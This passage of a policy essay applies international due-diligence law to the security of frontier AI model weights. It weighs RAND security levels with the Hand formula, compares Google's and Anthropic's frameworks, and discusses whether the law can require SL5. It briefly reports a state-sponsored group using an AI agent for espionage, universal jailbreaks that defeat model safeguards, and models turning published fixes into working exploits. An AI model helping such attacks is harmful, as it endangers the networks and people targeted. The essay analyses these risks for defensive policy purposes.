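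Layered defences can weaken faster than their individual layers do. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of two independent layers, the number of layers RAND requires at SL3, and so a 1 per cent chance of getting through both. If AI raises the chance for each layer to 30 per cent, the combined chance rises to 9 per cent. The company would then need four layers, as at SL4, to bring it back below 1 per cent. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since two of them may run on the same flawed operating system.

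Other measures have remained more effective over time. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows skilled and unskilled thieves equally. Requiring approval from two people still helps if someone steals one engineer's password. These measures work only if the attacker cannot switch them off, so the software that controls them needs especially strong protection.

AI has helped defenders with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program has a particular property. It used to be extremely expensive. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, or about $5 million if a person-year costs $250,000. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after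 fixing flaws it had found.

If a clause takes cost into account, this fall in price lets a regulator expect more. In 2024, a developer could reasonably have said that verifying the program that controls access to its weights would take years. That excuse is much weaker in late 2026, particularly for a company whose own model can write the proofs.

However, a proof covers only the property and the program that someone chose to verify. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Such a proof is valuable, but it does not protect against a bribed engineer or a tampered chip. *AI Security Priorities* still lists formal verification against unauthorised copying as something for the field to develop. It would be fair to expect proofs for a few small, critical programs near the weights, but premature to expect them for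 a whole data centre.

### Is a moving standard fair?

A company might object that it cannot obey a rule whose content keeps changing. It could spend heavily on security, lose its weights anyway, and then have a court find that it should have bought different protections. Even ordinary firms have this problem. According to *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), a study of how organisations apply NIS2, several bodies, including NIST and ENISA, publish complementary guidance, and organisations struggle to decide which to follow first.

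The Constitutional Court accepted this uncertainty where the alternative was unworkable rules or no rules at all. A transition period is one way to reduce it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 but applies in stages, including June and September 2026, with the last in December 2027.

Three years would be too long for many weight-security measures, because a developer may train several generations of models in that time, but it might be too short for measures that need new chips, which take years to design. Country A could give developers weeks to tighten their software updates and years to replace hardware, and require them to limit the number of copies of the weights in the meantime.

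The other safeguard is to judge people by what they could have known at the time. If attackers use a method that no expert had foreseen, its later discovery does not show that the developer was careless. The relevant time should usually be the period before the theft, not the day the developer designed its system. Otherwise a developer could keep a 2024 design indefinitely and argue that it was adequate when new. German nuclear law avoids a similar problem because, as BMUV notes, plants remain under continuous government supervision after licensing.

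Frontier developers also have less reason than most companies to complain of surprise. Their own models find many of the new flaws, and their security staff have advised on draft standards. Their main disadvantage is that governments keep secret much of what they know about state attackers. If A's intelligence service knew of a new way into data centres and told nobody, it would be unfair to blame the developer for missing it. A would be in a weaker position if C complained, because A knew and could have warned the developer. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, which would give developers fairer notice and leave A with fewer excuses.

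## Which security level would care in proportion to risk require?

A state-of-the-art clause keeps a law up to date, but it does not specify how strong an attacker a developer must prepare for. A company can have modern SL2 protection and still lose its weights to an intelligence agency. The Seabed Chamber left open how to determine the level of care that a particular risk requires.

To choose a security level for a given model, country A would have to ask what hostile actors could do with it, who would want it badly enough to attack, and how often those attackers would succeed at each level. It would then have to compare the danger with the cost of the next level up, and consider what it could afford and enforce.

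### The barge nobody was watching

American negligence law has a formula for this kind of comparison. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge had gone ashore the evening before.

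The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, found no general rule in a century of cases about unattended barges. The judge, who had also written the opinion on the tugs without radios, explained that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

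B < P × L

In other words, care requires a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent on average.

The values change with the circumstances. A barge is more dangerous when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs often move the boats around it. Hand counted more than money as part of the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking for failing to do so.

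Hand wrote the formula as if the precaution removed the whole risk. Most security measures remove only part of it, so P has to be the *reduction* in the chance of theft when the formula is applied to model weights.

### From SL3 to SL4: an invented example

Suppose that moving from SL3 to SL4 would cost a developer $1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no published estimates of either the cost or the reduction in risk. Because the chance of theft falls by seven percentage points, the move would save, on average, 7 per cent of the cost of a theft each year.

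| Total loss from a theft | Average yearly saving from SL4 | Yearly cost of SL4 | Does the formula require SL4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $350 million | $1 billion | No |
| About $14.3 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Break-even |
| $100 billion | $7 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

The developer may bear only part of the loss. If $10 billion of the $100 billion would fall on the company, SL4 saves it $700 million a year, which is less than the step costs. The company will not pay for it voluntarily, even though the total benefit to society is seven times the cost. Nevo, who helped devise RAND's security levels, gives a realistic example of a loss that falls mostly on others in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If a foreign government secretly plants backdoors in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

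Lawsuits could move some of the loss back to the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. But in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get, and the damage could exceed that cap. Similarly, a developer could pay damages only until it ran out of money. For the worst thefts, then, A could not rely on the threat of damages to produce the right level of security, and would have to require it.

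Each increase in security level should be judged by the risk it removes beyond the previous level. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to require tens of billions of dollars. Suppose they cost $30 billion, spread over ten years, and SL5 cuts the yearly risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Even ignoring running costs, a theft would have to cost $150 billion for the move from SL4 to SL5 to pay for itself. The calculation starts at 3 per cent because SL4 already cuts the risk from 10 per cent to that level.

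### Where the formula falls short

Hand's comparison works best for accidents that happen often and that money can repair. A company with a thousand barges will lose a few each year, so its average loss is a useful guide. A developer may have a very dangerous model stolen only once, but nobody can get the weights back afterwards. The risk also builds up over time. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 41 per cent, and at 3 per cent a year it is about 14 per cent. When the harm is irreversible, it is reasonable to spend somewhat more on a precaution than the average loss it would prevent.

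The probabilities are also unknown, because nobody has a record of thefts from which to calculate them and RAND's definitions give no figures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

A can avoid part of this problem by calculating how much risk SL4 must remove to justify its cost. If SL4 costs $1 billion and a theft would cost $100 billion, the step is worth taking if it removes at least one percentage point of yearly risk. Experts who disagree about whether it removes three points or seven can still agree that A should require it. If a theft would cost $20 billion, SL4 has to remove five points, so whether A should require it depends on which experts are right. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker,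 in which case SL4 would remove no risk and no loss could justify it.

Working backwards does not help much when the size of the loss is uncertain too. A 1 per cent chance that a stolen model would contribute to a $10 trillion catastrophe would add $100 billion to the expected loss, easily enough to justify SL4, but a 0.1 per cent chance would add only $10 billion, which is not enough by itself. Few people would claim to know the probability to within a factor of ten. The precautionary approach at least rules out treating it as zero when there are plausible signs of danger.

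More basically, international due diligence is not a pure cost-benefit test. Hand's formula adds up costs and losses as if one community bore them all. In the running example, A gets the jobs, the tax revenue and the use of the model, while patients in C's hospitals bear much of the risk and have no vote in A. The International Court of Justice told states to use all the means at their disposal to avoid significant harm to their neighbours' environment. It did not say that a state may skip a precaution whenever its own industry would lose more than the neighbour would. Costs still count, however, because the Seabed Chamber asked only for reasonably appropriate measures.

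The formula is therefore most useful for setting a minimum. If a security step is worth its cost even on cautious figures, A will struggle to explain why it did not require it. A may still have to require a step that costs slightly more than the formula supports if the harm would be grave and permanent.

### How developers match levels to capabilities

Two developers have published the reasoning that connects their models' abilities to RAND's levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, which is close to the Seabed Chamber's language. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) took effect in April and introduced a new level, SL2+. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, for instance through background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident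 response.

The table compares it with what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry in version 3.4 of its policy.

| What the model can do | Google's recommended level | Anthropic's recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources make chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | No separate level | Roughly SL4 |
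| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | No separate threshold |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | SL2+ (exploratory) | No separate threshold |
| Speed up AI development substantially | SL3 | Roughly SL4 if progress doubles because of automation |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | Roughly SL4 |

#### Weapons

Google argues for stopping at SL2+ on weapons because the people who would gain most from the model's help have few resources and are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 attack. A world-class weapons programme could steal the model but needs it less. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the thief and the user being the same. In the running example, one group of hackers steals the weights and a different group uses them. A criminal syndicate could sell a stolen model to people who could never have stolen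 it, or a careless spy agency could lose its copy.

Anthropic gave a related reason for leaving sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 security standard. The danger it had in mind would arise only if many people had a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. That may be true if the thief keeps the weights secret. But if the thief publishes them, the effect is much worse than that of a jailbreak, because the company can still fix a jailbreak.

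For new weapons, Anthropic considers a different attacker, a team with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists from leading programmes. It is concerned with weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and with models that could replace a type of specialist when there may be only hundreds in the world. The possible loss and the strength of the likely thief are both much greater than with known weapons, so a jump to SL4 makes sense.

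#### Cyberattacks

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only SL2+, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and the harm stronger security would do to innovation is therefore probably not justified. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks.

This is the weakest part of both mappings, because the evidence of real capability is unusually good. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reviews an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI agent against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In July 2026, British and American government testers published results for a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert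 about 20 hours to get through. The strongest closed models got all the way through in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a good guide to what a thief could do with them, though not to what ordinary customers can do.

Experts disagree about how fast defenders can adapt. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses developers' risk management, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to adapt. Woodward and Rogoyski give Delangue some support,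 since the AI-assisted campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But many hospitals have those weaknesses. It would be safe to apply Google's argument to a stolen model if the networks it could be used to attack were well run, but those of C's hospitals probably aren't.

#### Automated AI research

The two companies agree most closely about models that could do the work of AI researchers. Google recommends SL3 for a model that only speeds up research, because much of the speedup comes from the systems and working methods built around the model, which makes the weights alone worth less to a thief. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate research, despite the cost, because someone with enough computing power could use it to build far more capable models quickly, and there might be no effective defence.

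The need for computing power also limits who could use stolen weights for AI research. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A criminal gang could not do much of this research, so the thief to prepare for is a leading state or a state-backed company, and SL4 may not be enough to stop one.

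Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. It admits that the threshold has been hard to define and suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible. Earlier thresholds would be considerably better for a security rule, because a developer that started building SL4 only when it crossed the current one would spend the most dangerous period without it.

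### What the critics object to

Nevo criticised an earlier Google DeepMind framework for offering only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders. SL2+ partly addresses this. *Frontier Risk*'s review of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says that the company now commits to a higher security standard for misuse, though "commits" may be too strong. Google calls the levels recommendations to the whole field. It may accept a lower level if it judges its protection adequate, for instance because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, which is again the defence of industry custom.

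Nevo criticizes OpenAI more sharply because its framework at the time did not commit it to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would significantly increase the likelihood of chemical or biological terrorism.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found a more general gap. It scored 12 developers' frameworks, all older than the 2026 versions, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover only what the documents promise, so a company may do better in practice.

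Because of this omission, readers cannot check whether Google's SL2+ is proportionate. They would need to know how likely Google thinks a theft is at that level and how much harm it expects to follow. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could weaken across the industry if developers measure their risk against their competitors'.

Anthropic's policy shows how this might be avoided. If the company had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a model at the automated-research threshold, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It also promises similar delays to match competitors if all of them have strong protections. It makes no such promise when several developers are close together and some are careless, which is roughly the present situation and the one where a rule from A would make the most difference.

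### How much does a shrinking lead matter?

Google would recommend less security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. Hand's formula supports this, because L should include only the extra harm that the theft makes possible.

Open models have come close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. When its Chinese developer, Moonshot, announced it in October, one independent index ranked it behind only one closed model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so highly relative to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, put the gap at an average of four months from January to May 2026.

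Suppose a thief could cause $4 billion of extra harm for every month the stolen model stayed ahead of open models. With a 12-month lead, the theft would cause $48 billion of harm, and SL4 at $1 billion a year would easily be worth it. With a three-month lead, theft of the same model would cause $12 billion of harm, which is below the break-even point of $14.3 billion, so A's duty would stop at SL3.

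The gap is wider for some of the abilities that matter most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, estimates the gap in cyber capabilities in October 2026 at six to seven months. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the best open model of June 2026 trailed by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. At $4 billion a month, a lead of six or seven months is worth $24 billion to $28 billion, so SL4 is again worth its cost.

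A lead measured in months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a test of the open-weight Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot see and so cannot train for.

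Those comparisons mostly date a model from its release. A thief could take an unreleased model, which would add to the lead the months the developer would have kept it private. The lead may also grow if China restricts open releases, as it was apparently considering.

Measuring harm by the months of lead a thief gains is also too simple for some dangers. A thief who uses a stolen model to find hundreds of unknown software flaws in the first weeks can save them for later, and a thief who gets a new weapon design still has it after open models catch up. If the model can automate research, a few months' lead could let the thief build the next model and the one after that. For models that pose these dangers, a shrinking lead is a much weaker reason to require less security.

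Open models are becoming dangerous, but A still has a duty to protect closed ones. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stealing a closed model adds less harm when open models can already do this, but A can still prevent that additional harm, and its duty concerns what it can prevent.

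### What does stronger security really cost?

Slower research is probably a greater burden than paying for guards and hardware, because it delays useful products as well as profits. Google mentions the burden on innovation in almost every row of its mapping, and A should take it into account. A six-month delay to a model that helps find new medicines would be a loss to many people, including people in C.

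However, some of the cost to a single company is not a cost to society. When a developer says that SL4 would make it fall behind, it partly fears losing customers to a rival, and the rival gains what the developer loses. Most of that cost disappears if every developer in A has to meet the same level. Developers in A could still lose customers to competitors abroad, and a government may reasonably worry about losing its lead to a country without the rule. This is a good reason for A to seek agreement with other host states. It is a less convincing reason to require little security, because a stolen model would give a foreign competitor the lead at once.

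SL4 is harder to require of smaller firms, because much of its cost is the same for a company with 200 staff as for one with 20,000. The requirement could therefore drive small developers out or stop new ones from starting. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance burdens. That should mean exempting them when their models are less dangerous. Most of their models will be, because the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If a small company does train a model as dangerous as a large company's, the theft of that model would harm C just as much. An exemption based on company size would also give large developers a reason to put their weights in small subsidiaries. The Seabed Chamber had a similar concern about mining companies.

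A small developer could instead rent space in a facility that already meets the level. Nevo proposes that the American government own SL5 data centres and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. The government could begin with small pilot sites that only run models. In an emergency, these sites could also house a model that turned out to be more dangerous than its developer expected. More broadly, Nevo recommends developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later when to use them. This would cost much less than imposing SL5 on everyone, and it would shorten the time between discovering a danger and being able to guard against it.

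A must also be able to enforce what it requires. To test a claim of SL4, inspectors need to attack the system roughly as a foreign intelligence service would, and few private firms can do that. Nevo suggests quarterly exercises led by US government hackers, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the credentials of real employees. A state that employs such people can reasonably be expected to use them. A state that doesn't might do better to require less, and only what it can check, or to ask an ally for help.

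The United States would find it hard to argue that it lacks the authority. In June 2026 its Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Whatever the merits of the order, a government that can cause that much disruption within days can also require a developer to isolate its weight storage. It can also demand regular inspections, though these take more patience and staff than a single order.

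### A range by class of model

Weighing the danger, the likely thieves and the costs together gives a range of security levels. The table shows the lowest levels that A could comfortably defend as proportionate, assuming a rich host state.

| Class of model | Thieves to prepare for | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No more capable than open-weight models | Opportunists | SL1 to SL2 |
| Months ahead of open models, with no strong sign of a dangerous ability | Competitors and ordinary criminals | SL2 to SL3 |
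| Gives significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, or is modestly ahead of open models at cyberattacks | Criminal syndicates, insiders, and people who would sell or publish the weights | SL3 |
| Could replace scarce weapons experts, or is far ahead of open models at cyberattacks | State agencies | SL4 |
| Could automate AI research | Leading states making the theft a top priority | SL4 at least, and SL5 as far as it is achievable |

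The range is stricter than Google's mapping for weapons because a thief can pass the weights on. It is also stricter for cyberattacks because hospitals and similar targets adapt slowly. For automated research, it is close to both companies' recommendations. The lower rows of the table are less certain than the upper ones because ordinary criminals and their methods are fairly well understood, while the case for SL4 depends on how often state agencies would try to steal the weights and how much SL4 would hinder them, which RAND's experts disputed.

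"Far ahead" needs a definition that a regulator can apply. The difference in what the models can do is a better guide than the number of months between them, although months are easier to state. If the best open model fails at a task that would cause serious harm and the closed model usually succeeds, the lead is large even if it lasts only half a year. The browser test showed a gap of this kind, with no successes for the open model and 20 for the closed one. A stronger open model had appeared by December 2026, so A would need to repeat the comparison every few months and use the newest results.

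On this evidence, the leading closed models need at least SL3 now, and there is a good case for requiring SL4 for those strongest at cyberattacks. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, they were close to the minimum for the third row and well short of the fourth. A government acting proportionately could require full SL3 immediately, introduce the cheaper SL4 measures for the newest models, and set a deadline for the remaining SL4 measures.

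The security level for a model can be lowered later. Once open models match it, A could let the developer move the old weights to ordinary servers and use the SL4 facility for the successor, which will usually be the model most worth stealing.

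## Can the law require protection that no one can yet provide?

If a model could automate AI research, a leading state might make stealing it a top priority, so care in proportion to risk seems to require SL5. No developer claims to have SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of it and that, without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

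Country A seems to have only bad options. If it requires SL5 immediately, no developer can comply. Requiring only the security that developers can provide today will leave the models that most need protection vulnerable to the most motivated thieves.

### What a state must do with the means it has

International courts have dealt with states that said, or might have said, that they could not prevent a harm. On 4 November 1979, militants took over the United States embassy in Tehran. No police officer, soldier or official tried to stop the attack, which lasted about three hours. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), usually known as Tehran Hostages, the International Court of Justice found too little evidence that the militants had attacked on Iran's behalf. It held Iran responsible for its own inaction, because Iran had a duty to take "all appropriate steps" to protect the embassy.

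The judges assessed what Iran was able to do by looking at what it had done on other occasions. In February 1979 Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the ambassador after an armed attack, and three days before the November takeover the police had protected the embassy from a large crowd. When militants invaded an Iraqi consulate two days after the takeover, the authorities promptly got them out. The Court concluded that Iran knew its duty, knew the embassy urgently needed help, had the means to provide it and completely failed to do so.

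A court could assess A's capacity in a similar way. If A already vets the staff of nuclear plants, or has government hackers who test its power grid, it could use the same means to protect weights. But Iran's case was easy, because Iran had dealt with a very similar attack only eight months earlier. The judgment does not settle what happens when a state tries hard and still lacks the means to succeed.

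The *Bosnian Genocide* case is more helpful. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) found that Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the genocide, though it did not hold Yugoslavia responsible for committing the genocide or for complicity in it. Yugoslavia claimed it had been powerless, but the Court thought this hard to reconcile with Yugoslavia's known influence over the Bosnian Serb army.

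In paragraph 430, the Court said that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide. A state is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures that were within its power and might have contributed to prevention. Its capacity depends partly on its distance from the events, its links with the people involved, and what international law allows it to do. But a state cannot defend itself by showing that all its reasonable efforts would still have failed. The Court added that the combined efforts of several states might succeed where one state's would not.

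The Court said that it was not laying down a rule for every duty of prevention, and few harms compare with genocide. But its reasoning about futile efforts depends more on the kind of duty than on the gravity of the harm. If the law judges a state by its efforts, a state that did very little cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that doing more would have been useless, and the same should be true for model weights.

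### What a theft would prove

Suppose A lets a developer protect a very dangerous model at SL2 when SL4 is achievable. A foreign intelligence service then steals the weights in an operation that SL4 would not have stopped either. On the Court's reasoning, A cannot defend itself by arguing that SL4 would also have failed. But if A had required SL4, tested it and added whatever further protection it could, the same theft would not show that A had broken its duty.

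The Court's remark about combined efforts applies well to this kind of theft. Security that only slows the thieves may give country B time to find the hackers on its territory, or an ally's intelligence service time to notice the operation and warn the developer.

If the injured state seeks compensation, it matters whether better security would have prevented the theft. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice could not conclude with enough certainty that proper efforts would have averted the massacre, so it declared that Serbia had broken its duty but awarded Bosnia no compensation for that breach. Country C might get the same result if the thief was a leading state. If an ordinary criminal gang had beaten SL2 security, C could argue much more convincingly that SL3 would have stopped the theft. Compensation would therefore be hardest to win for the models that need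 SL5.

Timing may also cause C difficulty. Under paragraph 431, the duty to act begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. But the state breaks its duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, so a careless but lucky government would not be in breach. C might do better to rely on the duty to make and enforce adequate rules, which the Court recognised in Pulp Mills. A could break that duty before any theft. Such a duty would be valuable for SL5, because the work has to start years before anyone needs the protection.

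### How far away is SL5?

Reaching SL5 partly depends on building new facilities. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan can both allow full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. A very secure data centre is unlikely to be built without government support, and Nevo wants a feasibility study before anyone builds one at full scale. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add the necessary capabilities at short notice.

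Companies also need help that only governments can give. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said SL5 differs from the lower levels because industry and government have to build it together. Thiergart considered the American security clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Screening them properly may require changes to employment law. Nevo finds a precedent for such changes in the US nuclear regulator's rules.

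AI companies also lack intelligence about state threats. *AI Security Priorities* describes these threats as more than any single company can address. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise. According to Constantin, OpenAI has reportedly hired people from the CIA. Former intelligence officers bring useful experience, but they cannot simply pass on their old agency's current intelligence.

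Governments may already have some of the missing technology. Nevo notes that the United States has in the past declined to share some of its methods for protecting hardware against tampering. A court asking what means were available to A should count such methods, although A might have good reasons to keep some of them secret.

Some technical problems remain unsolved. A chip can check that each operation is authorised, but current designs do not stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues describe two promising approaches: a research design for a more independent chip, and allowing only operations verified in advance. The second approach would not need the chip manufacturer's help but might be harder to put into practice. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart also left open whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

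New attacks may make SL5 harder to reach. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The draft SL5 standard relies on encryption. If the discoveries affect its encryption methods, companies will have to replace those methods before they can claim SL5.

Sceptics, including some of RAND's experts, doubt that any of this would be enough. One reason is that a developer cannot lock away a model it is using, because staff must maintain the machines, suppliers must deliver parts, and the model's answers must leave the system. A state that can spend years on the attack needs only one of these routes. Sceptics also expect companies to reject the most disruptive measures, adopt weaker ones, and call them equivalent.

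The sceptics may well be right that no working system can prevent theft indefinitely, but for many models a delay would be enough. If open models will match a stolen model within a year, delaying the theft by a year prevents most of the extra harm. Their argument is much more serious for a model that can automate research, because a hostile state might gain a lasting advantage from only a few months' use.

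SL5 could come too late even on an optimistic timetable. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the SL5 Task Force hopes developers can reach SL5 by 2028 at the earliest, but OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by then. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the effort was probably about three years late but still worth making, partly because it would make attacks much more expensive.

### Best efforts, deadlines and stopgaps

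A could require every developer to provide the highest level of protection that is feasible now. This option most closely matches paragraph 430 and the Seabed Chamber's "best possible efforts", and it does not demand the impossible. Its effect depends on what counts as feasible. If the test is what a company can do alone without delaying its products, the rule would require little more than industry custom. Because the international duty belongs to A, the test should include what A can contribute, such as vetting, intelligence and skilled testers. That would raise the required level above what a company could reach alone.

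A best-efforts rule gives no one a strong reason to make SL5 feasible, because a developer could comply by doing its best each year with the chips and buildings it already had, without ever getting better ones. A could address this by setting deadlines. For instance, it might require a developer to choose a site and give chip manufacturers its specifications by the end of 2027, open a pilot facility in 2028, and be ready to move its most dangerous model into an SL5 facility by the end of 2029.

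Inspectors could check these steps fairly easily, because they would not have to estimate whether a system could stop a foreign intelligence service. A would also need deadlines for its own work, since a company cannot finish vetting its staff if the government never sets up the process. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a given level, which could make the deadlines easier to meet.

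A deadline may come too late, since a rule that takes full effect in 2029 does not protect a model that a developer trains in 2027. A could bring the deadline forward if a model reached the dangerous capability early, but the building would not be finished any sooner.

Until the facility is ready, A could require compensating measures, which reduce the risk in other ways. A developer can delete spare copies, keep the model off the internet, and limit how many people can reach the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of helping a thief, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63 per cent with 1,000 people and about 5 per cent with 50.

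These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the benefit of cutting access, because a spy agency would concentrate on the 50 people who remained. Cutting access also reduces productivity, and Thiergart warned that strict compartmentalisation of the kind common in American government programmes would reduce it more than AI companies could bear. That is a strong objection to compartmentalising a whole company, but a much weaker one to compartmentalising the weights of a single dangerous model.

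A would struggle to excuse not requiring such measures, since many need no new technology and take only days or weeks. But it should not let a developer present them as SL5. The developer should have to explain which attacks each measure makes harder and which would still work. A could then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and other governments could prepare for it.

### Does a duty to abstain turn effort into a ban?

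Sometimes the remaining risk will be unacceptable, and A could then forbid the developer to train or keep the model until protection improves. German nuclear law works this way, as the Constitutional Court explained in its decision on the Kalkar reactor.

One objection is that such a rule would turn a requirement of effort into a ban. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, but if no available level of security is good enough, a developer can comply only by not having the model.

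Defenders of the rule can reply that a government can always refuse a licence, because refusing requires no new technology. A court could judge the decision by what the government knew at the time, whether or not a theft followed. In this sense, a duty to refuse is still an obligation of conduct.

The reply answers the complaint about impossibility, but it does not show that A has to abstain. Any government can prevent an industrial accident by banning the industry. Uruguay could have avoided all risk from its pulp mill by refusing to allow it, yet the International Court of Justice did not require this. A would have to abstain only if that were a *reasonably* available means of preventing harm. That depends on how grave the danger is and what people would lose without the model, including medicines or defences it might help develop.

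A might also argue that abstaining is pointless because another country will train a similar model anyway. Paragraph 430 weakens this argument, since a state cannot excuse its own inaction by showing that it could not have succeeded alone. If every host state used this excuse, none would hold back. The argument is stronger when an equally capable model is already public, because A's restraint would then contribute almost nothing.

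The case is harder if A's restraint would give the lead to a country with worse security. The model might then be easier to steal, which could put C in more danger. The genocide judgment is of little help here, because trying to prevent a massacre does not normally mean giving up something valuable or helping a less careful state. To rely on this argument, A would at least need evidence that the other country was close behind, and it should first try to reach an agreement.

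A duty to abstain is therefore easiest to defend for a small class of models. The possible harm would have to be grave and irreversible, and someone able to cause it would have to have a serious chance of stealing the model despite the best feasible security and all reasonable compensating measures. The duty should end when better protection becomes available or when comparable public models remove most of the added danger.

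A developer can abstain without destroying a model that already exists. It may discover a dangerous ability only after training, when no SL5 facility is ready to take the weights. It could then stop running the model, delete all but one encrypted copy, and store that copy offline, with several people each holding part of the key. Guarding a file that nobody uses is much easier than guarding a model that runs on thousands of chips. The developer could start running the model again later.

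### When the state could have started earlier

Suppose C brings a claim in 2030, and A argues that it could not have required SL5 because no suitable data centre existed. Whether this is a good defence should depend on why there was none.

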